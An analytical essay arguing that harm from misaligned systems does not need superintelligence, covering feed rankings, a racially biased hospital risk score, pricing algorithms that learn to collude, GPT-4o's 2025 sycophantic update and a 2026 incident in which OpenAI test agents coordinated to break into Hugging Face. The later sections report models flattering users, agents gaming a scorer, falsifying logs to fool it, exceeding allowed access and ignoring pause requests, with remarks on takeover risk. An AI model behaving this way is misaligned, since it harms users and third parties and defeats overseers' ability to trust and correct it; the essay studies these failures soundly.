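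The longest test of alternatives comes from Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They changed the feeds of users on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, using a browser extension. The 9,386 participants kept their normal feeds or received one of five new rankings:

- one that raised posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
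- one that also lowered insults and moral outrage
- one that replaced political posts with others that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- one that replaced them with posts that a language model expected both parties to value
- one that added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum

Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Only two rankings had a significant effect individually, the one that lowered insults and the one that added news.

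Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers had announced ten main outcomes in advance, and the polarization result passed only the usual threshold for significance, so it could be partly luck. All five rankings pointed in the same direction, though, which supports the result. The project's own blog post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, acknowledges that the change is small and reports that short surveys inside people's feeds found no effect.

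The Meta experiments could easily have missed an effect this small, because their margins of error on affective polarization were about 0.03 standard deviations.

On desktop computers, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X's own ranking had been the best possible one for holding attention, any change should have reduced the time people spent there. X may have been optimising for something else, or optimising for attention imperfectly. Either way, a company can't assume that people would spend less time on a less divisive feed.

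### Exposure time and other people's posts

These experiments also cast doubt on DialecticEel's assumption that effects grow in proportion to exposure. Piccardi and colleagues measured a change of about two degrees after one week. At that rate, the change would reach about 30 degrees in three or four months. Stray and colleagues measured a change of 1.5 degrees in their last survey, when participants had used the new rankings for roughly that long. The studies changed different posts and measured polarization differently, but one treatment is unlikely to have been 20 times weaker than the other. The effect probably grows mostly at the start and then levels off. Longer exposure may sustain it without making it much larger.

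A shift of 1.5 degrees would hardly be noticeable in one person, but a platform could cause it in millions of people at once. Whether this causes serious harm depends on what people do when they feel slightly colder towards the other party. Stray and colleagues found no change in support for violence.

All these experiments could underestimate the effect of feeds, because they changed what some people saw while politicians, journalists and everyone else went on posting for the ordinary algorithm. DialecticEel argues that much of the harm comes from those people learning what the algorithm rewards. The experiments kept that behaviour fixed and measured only the effect of the ranking program. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, its most successful writers would have a reason to change what they post. Stray and colleagues expect this to make the benefits larger, but nobody has run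 that experiment.

It would also be a mistake to blame feeds for every harm that the experiments cannot measure. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap in Americans' feelings towards the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. Much of that growth came before social media platforms began ranking posts.

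## A hospital risk score and price-setting software

Medical cost is a proxy objective, as engagement is for a social media feed, but it is easier to check against what people care about because hospital records show both how much patients' care cost and how ill they were. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used such records in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* to examine a commercial risk score that health systems across the United States relied on.

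Health systems use these scores to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, which is expensive and therefore limited. Industry estimates suggest that tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra care. A score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

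### Equal cost and unequal illness

The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The program used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their costs the following year. It predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the program only against cost would have found almost no racial bias.

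But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia.

This happens because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, jobs that leave little time for appointments, and lower trust in doctors, all of which reduce spending without making patients healthier. They also cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

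Suppose, using invented figures, that each chronic condition adds $4,000 to a white patient's annual cost and $3,200 to a Black patient's, and that patients qualify for extra care at $16,000. A white patient then qualifies with four conditions, while a Black patient needs five. Even a program that predicted every patient's cost exactly would produce this disparity.

Extra information could even make the selection worse. If people who live far from a clinic cost less, a program given that distance would predict cost more accurately by giving them lower scores, although they may need more help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of predictors, as well as the choice of target, affects who gets a place.

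### What a different target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new programs on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They compared the patients each program placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
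| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. It also identified more illness overall, so the hospital could have treated the two groups more fairly without helping fewer sick people. The score would have predicted cost somewhat less accurately.

The study's best-known figure, an increase in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers took the original program's list and replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real program would have to predict, and it made swaps in only one direction. The table is therefore a better guide to what a hospital could expect from changing the target.

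Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the scheme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Doctors could see a patient's records, but the score determined which patients they were asked to consider.

### After the study

The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the findings. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same data and training method but tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

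On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the program, and told it to show that the program was not racially biased or stop using it (Becker's Hospital Review, *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*). UnitedHealth had responded to the study by welcoming its "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost" (Fierce Healthcare, *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*). The model did predict cost well, but the bias arose because it was predicting cost.

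Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that he wanted manufacturers to run basic audits before a product affected a real patient. More than four years later, Senator Ron Wyden made a similar point, telling a Senate hearing that such a flawed system had come into general use because "there was nobody watching" (Wyden, 2024).

An audit needs a good measure of illness, though, and a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes. The new target is better because it is closer to what the hospital wants to know, but it could still miss people with poor access to care.

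### Programs that learn what to charge

The risk score was trained on old records, but some pricing programs learn by trial and error. They set a price, measure the profit and adjust. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two such programs would compete in a simulated market.

Each program used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an estimated value for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation is the pair of prices the two firms charged last time. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each round the program updates one entry:

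new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price charged and π is the firm's own profit in that round. The last term is the highest value in the table for the next situation, s′. The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ sets how much future profit counts compared with current profit.

With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, suppose the entries for charging a high price and for undercutting a rival both stand at 100. If the program charges the high price, it earns 8, and the best entry for the next situation is also 100. The high-price entry rises to 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (8 + 95) = 100.45. If the program undercuts its rival instead, it earns 12, but the rival's response leads to a situation whose best entry is only 90. The undercutting entry falls to 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (12 + 85.5) ≈ 99.6. A program can therefore learn to avoid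 a price cut that raises immediate profit, without any concept of a cartel.

The programs usually charged the price with the highest value but sometimes picked one at random, which they did less often over time. Each unit cost 1 to make. Two firms that each maximised profit for a single round would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist about 1.9. When both programs settled on the same price, the most common one was 1.78. Across different settings for learning and exploration, they gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought. The share was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

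Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program that made the cut earned less profit than if it had left its price alone. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that they could not respond to a cut, most of the extra profit disappeared.

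### Objections to the simulations

With typical settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle into stable behaviour, which is 97 years if prices change once an hour. Calvano and colleagues pointed out that prices start rising well before then, and that firms can train a program in a simulation before using it. The second point is only partly convincing, because programs learn to coordinate with a particular rival. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

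Faster methods also exist, so slow learning is no longer a reason to dismiss the risk. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which a version of Q-learning with a neural network reached high prices sooner, though with slightly lower profits. With ten firms, profits were still a little above the competitive level. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), a more advanced class of algorithms learned collusive prices much faster than the original programs, but in only some of the runs.

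Whether pricing programs collude also depends on how they are set up. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude, and says there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. The programs above learn only about the price they have just charged. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites research that found they end up competing if they also update the values of the prices they did not charge, using an estimate of what each would have earned.

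These results show that learning software does not always set high prices. But a firm chooses its own algorithm and settings, and it has no reason to prefer ones that lead to lower profits. Random exploration also costs money, so a firm would normally want less of it over time.

The most recent challenge, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), disputes that the punishments keep prices high. It repeated the original simulation and again found high prices. A price cut lasting one round was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as before. But when the study held one program's strategy fixed and calculated the best possible response, that response earned 17.5% more on average. On this account, prices stay high because neither program tries the better strategy, and the punishments deter only crude price cuts, such as those lasting one round.

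Calvano and colleagues had made a similar calculation, and in most settings their programs earned within 0.5% of the best response. The two results are hard to reconcile. The difference affects whether economists would call this behaviour collusion, which they often define by the use of rewards and punishments, but it matters much less to customers, who pay higher prices either way. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) discusses programs that reach high prices even though they keep too little information to threaten each other.

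### German petrol stations

Simulations cannot show whether this happens in real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became available. Adoption raised a station's margin, the difference between the retail and wholesale price, but only if the station had competitors nearby.

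The clearest result comes from places with exactly two stations, where Assad and colleagues found in their 2020 working paper that average margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. For example, a margin of 8 cents a litre would rise to about 10 cents. If petrol cost €1.40 a litre, each driver would pay less than 2% more, but the total across the market would be large.

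The obvious weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption of the software from the stations' behaviour. A station that started changing its prices more often because of a new manager or supplier could be mistaken for an adopter. Random mistakes of this kind would mix adopters with other stations and make the effect look smaller than it was. They would exaggerate the effect only if whatever changed the pricing pattern also raised margins independently of the software.

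Assad and colleagues tried to rule this out by using adoption decisions made at a brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions in any one town. Margins also rose only at stations with local competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had simply helped stations respond to demand, or if better-run stations had bought it, one would expect margins to rise at local monopolies too.

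The study doesn't show how margins rose. The stations' software may not have used anything like Q-learning, and two stations may have bought it from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, discuss the possibility that a supplier acts as the hub of a cartel among its customers. They conclude only that adoption "may have softened competition". This caution is reasonable, and it applies more to the cause of the rise in margins than to the rise itself.

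### Whose objective counts

Judging the risk score and the pricing programs by their designers' intentions gives different results from judging them by the interests of the people they affect.

The risk score predicted cost, as its maker intended. Obermeyer and colleagues call this a reasonable choice, since the schemes were partly meant to save money and most of the industry predicted cost too. But hospitals used the score to find people with complex medical needs, and it was a poor guide to those needs. It therefore worked well only for someone who cared about cost alone, and it failed both the doctors who used it and the patients it passed over.

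Each pricing program maximised its own firm's profit, and the firms earned more than they would have by competing. The designers would find little to correct, unless their firm objected to high prices on principle or feared a lawsuit. But the programs are misaligned by the standard of the people affected, because buyers pay more and some go without.

Society lets firms pursue profit largely because competition forces them to serve buyers in order to earn it. Profit is a tolerable proxy for serving buyers while competition lasts, and software that weakens competition makes it a worse one. The market as a whole can then fairly be called misaligned, even though sellers have always wanted high prices and each program does what its owner wants.

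A safety method that made a pricing program follow its owner's wishes more closely would not help customers, and could hurt them if it helped the program learn faster.

### A better target or a change in the law

The manufacturer could easily fix the hospital risk score by keeping its data and methods but predicting something closer to illness. Hospitals had a reason to want this because they were trying to find sick people. New York also forbids insurers to rely on discriminatory algorithms, so the law could press a company to adopt a fix that already existed.

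A firm with a profitable pricing program has no similar reason to change what the program optimizes. If it made the program account for buyers' interests and its rival did not, it would probably lose money. The pressure to change has to come from outside the firm, and competition law is the obvious source.

That law was written for people who make agreements. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that high prices reached without communication are generally lawful in the United States, and that every case brought there over pricing algorithms has alleged some form of agreement. In August 2024, for example, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that competing landlords had agreed to share private data through it. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would restrict the use of such data. Neither the lawsuit nor the settlement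 would apply to two programs like those in the simulations, which share only public prices.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could obtain a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated version of its market, which they could not do with a human manager. But *Learning to Charge More* warns that a regulator who looked only for punishment of price cuts might clear programs that keep prices high in some other way. The paper also mentions a proposal for a statistical audit, which would use the data a program has collected to check whether its behaviour is plausibly non-collusive.

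Regulators could also try to disrupt coordination, for instance by making firms replace or retrain their programs. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* found that coordination fell by 80% when programs from separate runs were paired and their strategies were fixed. But real programs keep learning, and those in the original study soon raised their prices again when paired with new ones. A single disruption might therefore lower prices only briefly.

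A simpler law would forbid high prices, however they came about. But courts would then have to decide what the competitive price should have been, and a shop that charged more because its costs had risen could be accused of collusion. The hospital case was easier in this respect, because everyone could agree that the sickest patients should come first.

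## A flattering chatbot and the agent break-ins of 2026

The hospital's risk score predicted one quantity, and each pricing program maximised one firm's profit. No single quantity measures how good a chatbot's answer is, so developers of general-purpose models combine several, and a new combination can change how a model responds to all its users. OpenAI changed the combination for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025, and the model began flattering users. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company to improve their test scores. Nobody classed the models in either case as superintelligent.

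### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, and users soon complained. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

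OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are

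frank answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

The flattering answer scores higher once *w* is more than a third. If one change gives ratings a fifth of the weight, the frank answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. A second change of the same size raises *w* to 0.4, and the flattering answer then scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Something like this may be why each of OpenAI's changes looked beneficial when its staff tested it separately.

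OpenAI did not test a new model for sycophancy, the usual name for excessive agreement or flattery, before releasing it. The results of its automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well.

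The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured ratings, preferences between answers and usage, which reflect much the same approval that the new training signal rewarded. Checking the hospital's risk score only against cost would have been a similar mistake. The expert testers were judging something else, and OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to them.

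OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the update was misaligned with its designers' standard as well as its users' interests. That made it easier to correct than the pricing programs, which did what their owners wanted. However, a company that wants users to come back may be slow to remove flattery they enjoy.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common flattery is and how it affects people. They gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer in every post, but the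 models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel for which most people would blame them, and read either a flattering or a critical answer. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Half used a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and half used a less agreeable one. The table shows how the people who got flattery differed from the others.

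| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the answer's tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, varying its supposed author | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, these differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants still thought the flattering answers were better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. It made no difference whether the answer sounded warm or mechanical, or whether participants thought a person had written it. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) add that the flattering answers mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may be part of the explanation.

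Participants reported their intentions just after a short conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. For the live chat, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous quarrels, so some of the people who felt more justified afterwards may have been right. The experiments also compared one chatbot with another, so they can't show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than no chatbot.

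Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who had no chatbot, and got a more reassuring result. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more flattering, or went straight to their decision.

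The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. Accuracy on questions with a correct answer improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

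Extra flattery removed most of this benefit, but even the more flattering chatbot left people no further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think the advice contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. Their results fit those of Cheng and colleagues, since people in both studies did worse with more flattery. The subject also matters, because a flattering adviser can still give someone a relevant fact about an investment but has only that person's account of a quarrel.

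The two studies had conflicting findings about what users want. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This may mean that commercial models already flatter users about as much as users like, so companies have little reason to add more flattery, though the result gives them no reason to reduce it either.

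Other experiments suggest that flattery can distort beliefs. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but brought them no closer to the rule. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solving problems corrected more of their mistaken beliefs with a less sycophantic chatbot. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models did not shift people's attitudes in those experiments. Attitudes sometimes shifted, but only with models that had been made especially flattering or especially critical for the study.

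Telling people about the flattery may help only partly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates perfectly logical users talking to a chatbot that tends to confirm what they already think. Some of them became almost certain of something false. This still happened, though much less often, when the users suspected flattery. The simulation shows that a person doesn't have to be foolish or ill to be misled this way, but it can't show how often this happens to real people.

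In the most serious claims, families of people who killed themselves have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. The research does not settle these allegations. Cheng and colleagues write only that reports have "linked" sycophantic AI to self-harm and suicide, and Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* says that GPT-4o's capacity for emotional manipulation "may have played a significant role" in several suicides. Experiments in which ordinary adults discuss minor quarrels reveal little about how a flattering model affects someone in a crisis.

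GPT-4o could do widespread harm because so many people used and trusted it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand asked about a quarrel while the update was running, half a million people got advice from a model inclined to take their side. A flattering friend reaches far fewer people, who may know to discount what the friend says. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery had a larger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

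### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and each was supposed to work alone. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request but without payment, found that about 1,200 of the agents had set up a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

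The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

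*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task within about four hours, so they did not need to steal the answers to the test, which many people assumed was their aim. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some had read that ExploitGym checks whether an agent found the answer in the intended way, and they expected to fail because they had cheated.

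OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check. Most of the agents already had what they needed for a good score, and the attack could not improve it. OpenAI used the score as a proxy for how well its models could hack. The agents pursued the score so hard that they attacked an outside company over a rule that wasn't being enforced. OpenAI also found that this general kind of cheating had become more common while it trained the main model involved, and that the training had rewarded it.

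Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. However, they did try to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the scorer. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, points out in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that a human reviewer might rely on the same records.

Other companies have had similar problems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. METR had already documented dozens of lesser incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

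### Persistence, numbers and speed

ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the attack, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told TechCentral.ie that the impossible tasks had "essentially triggered" the incident (*Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*). Letting the agents report that they were stuck might well have prevented it. But people often ask for impossible things without realising it, and an agent that responds by breaking into a third party's computers would also be dangerous outside a test.

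One agent's discovery became an attack because there were so many agents. When an agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours. One day of work by each of the 700 agents would equal about three years of working days for one person. A human employee who wanted to attack another company would have to persuade colleagues to help, and any of them might refuse or tell a manager. Some of the agents did write that the attack was probably unauthorised. One hesitated for that reason, and another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

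The agents were also fast. The worst of the attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July and was over before anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

### Whether the agents were too skilled to count

DialecticEel's post was about systems of low intelligence, but these agents were expert hackers. They found weaknesses unknown to the software's owners and combined several of them. A 2023 chatbot with the same tasks and the same goal of a high score would have failed the test and harmed nobody. The attack shows that a misaligned system can be dangerous without being superintelligent, but it is poor evidence that weak systems are dangerous.

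The agents' abilities were very uneven, though. Besides misunderstanding the scorer, they got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Transformer expects the first society-wide harms from AI to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in everything else. The agents come close to that description, though METR's findings don't establish that they were better than the best human hackers. With better judgement, they might have realised that the attack was pointless. But if they had still cared only about the score, better judgement might also have helped them cheat without being noticed.

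Some of the danger came from the agents' cooperation. OpenAI says that pooling their work made them far more capable than any one of them might have been alone. Nobody has tested how much less skilled the agents could have been and still succeeded as a group. OpenAI also expects many other models, including open ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, so the need for expert skill offers less protection each year.

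Cotra thinks the attack was more than halfway from the cheating she knew of six months earlier to a complete AI takeover. This is a personal judgement that can't be checked against any scale. The agents gathered passwords and access to computers, which would also help a system trying to take over, but most of them did so for a test score.

The GPT-4o update is better evidence for DialecticEel's view. A model needs very little skill to tell someone they were right. It does have to write well enough for people to trust it with their problems, but chatbots could do that long before any of them could break into a company.

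### What the failures taught and what else could have taught it

Sotala and Christiano both argue that safety researchers learn a lot from more capable systems. Researchers did learn something from these failures, but the people harmed had not consented.

Most of what OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o update was available beforehand. Ren and colleagues had included sycophancy among their safety benchmarks in 2024. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and some were researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company hadn't made that work part of its release process. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said it will block a release over a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. It could have done both before April 2025 without building a more capable model.

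The release was also a poor way to find out how flattery affects people, because it had no comparison group. Cheng and colleagues learned more by studying 2,405 volunteers. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but it could have found this out by asking its users.

The attack on Hugging Face supports Sotala's argument better. Nobody could have watched hundreds of agents organise themselves before agents were capable of it. Cotra lists five things she was badly wrong about when the investigation began, including how many agents took part and what their goals were. Researchers could hardly have learned the right answers from weaker models.

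The lessons from the break-ins required capable agents, but not an attack on Hugging Face. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what this meant. If OpenAI had investigated in May, it could have learned that supposedly isolated agents were cooperating. It could then have studied how far they would go by giving them imitation companies to attack on a closed network. METR now wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

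OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and it helped persuade AI companies to pause some of their work and discuss slowing down. An experiment on a closed network would probably have alarmed fewer people. The companies' response may turn out to be the attack's most valuable result, but it depended on the damage being small enough to recover from.

Even after the attack, outsiders could study only part of what had happened. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. It left out the message boards that agents had used since May, their break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July, and whether the company's safeguards were good enough.

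## Whether the case about misalignment needs superintelligence

The feeds, the hospital risk score, the pricing programs, the flattering version of GPT-4o and the agents that attacked Hugging Face have little in common as software. But one argument covers the worry about all of them:

1. A system optimises a proxy objective.
2. The proxy departs from what people care about, in a way that hurts some of them.
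3. The system acts on a large scale.
4. People are slow to correct it.

If all four premises are true, the system does a lot of harm before anyone stops it. The premises don't include superintelligence. A system does have to be good enough at something for people to use it widely, but it doesn't always have to be very capable. In the pricing simulations, a table of 3,375 numbers was enough to keep prices high.

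A rough estimate of the harm is

harm ≈ N × h × T

where N is the number of people the system affects, h is the average harm to each of them per day and T is the number of days before someone corrects it. If a program overcharges ten million people by $1 a day, it costs them $30 million if the correction takes three days and about $11 billion if it takes three years. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o quickly, since it began restoring the old version three days after it finished releasing the new one. The pricing programs are at the other extreme, because their owners have no wish to correct them.

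The argument still needs evidence for each premise in each case. For instance, social media feeds reach billions of people, but experiments have measured only small effects on each person.

### What superintelligence would add

The familiar argument about superintelligence often relies on two theses, which Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same few subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible stops people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips, and may eventually use their bodies as material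 for more.

Such a system would change every term in the estimate. People who noticed the problem could no longer fix it, so T would have no upper limit. A system that controlled factories, power stations and computers could also kill everyone in a single catastrophe. Kasirzadeh points out that each computer it took over would make it better at taking over more, and nothing would slow this process.

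Current systems also escape correction, but mostly because people protect them, as the owners of pricing programs do. OpenAI's agents resisted crudely by trying to falsify the records of what they had done, but the company caught them in about a week.

A system might be very good at resisting correction without being superintelligent. Transformer ties the risk of losing control to AGI, a lower threshold, and Kasirzadeh notes that some researchers think extreme abilities in a few areas could be enough. Someone who is sure that nobody can build a superintelligence therefore has good reason to worry less about an unstoppable machine, though not to dismiss the possibility. They should still worry just as much about a flawed system that stays in use for three years.

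### Doubts about superintelligence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the idea that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Harris explains in *Summary* that each round of improvement is supposed to leave a system better equipped for the next. Thorstad thinks that the philosophers who defend this idea have not justified their assumptions about growth. For example, good ideas tend to get harder to find, so a more intelligent system may also face harder problems. Bostrom suggested that a system might improve rapidly by absorbing far more data. Thorstad replies that humanity as a whole already has those data and has made only limited progress with them.

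A small difference in the assumptions can greatly change the outcome. If each round makes a system 20% more capable, it is more than 100 times as capable after 26 rounds. But if the gain halves each round, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, the system never becomes more than about 46% more capable than it was at the start.

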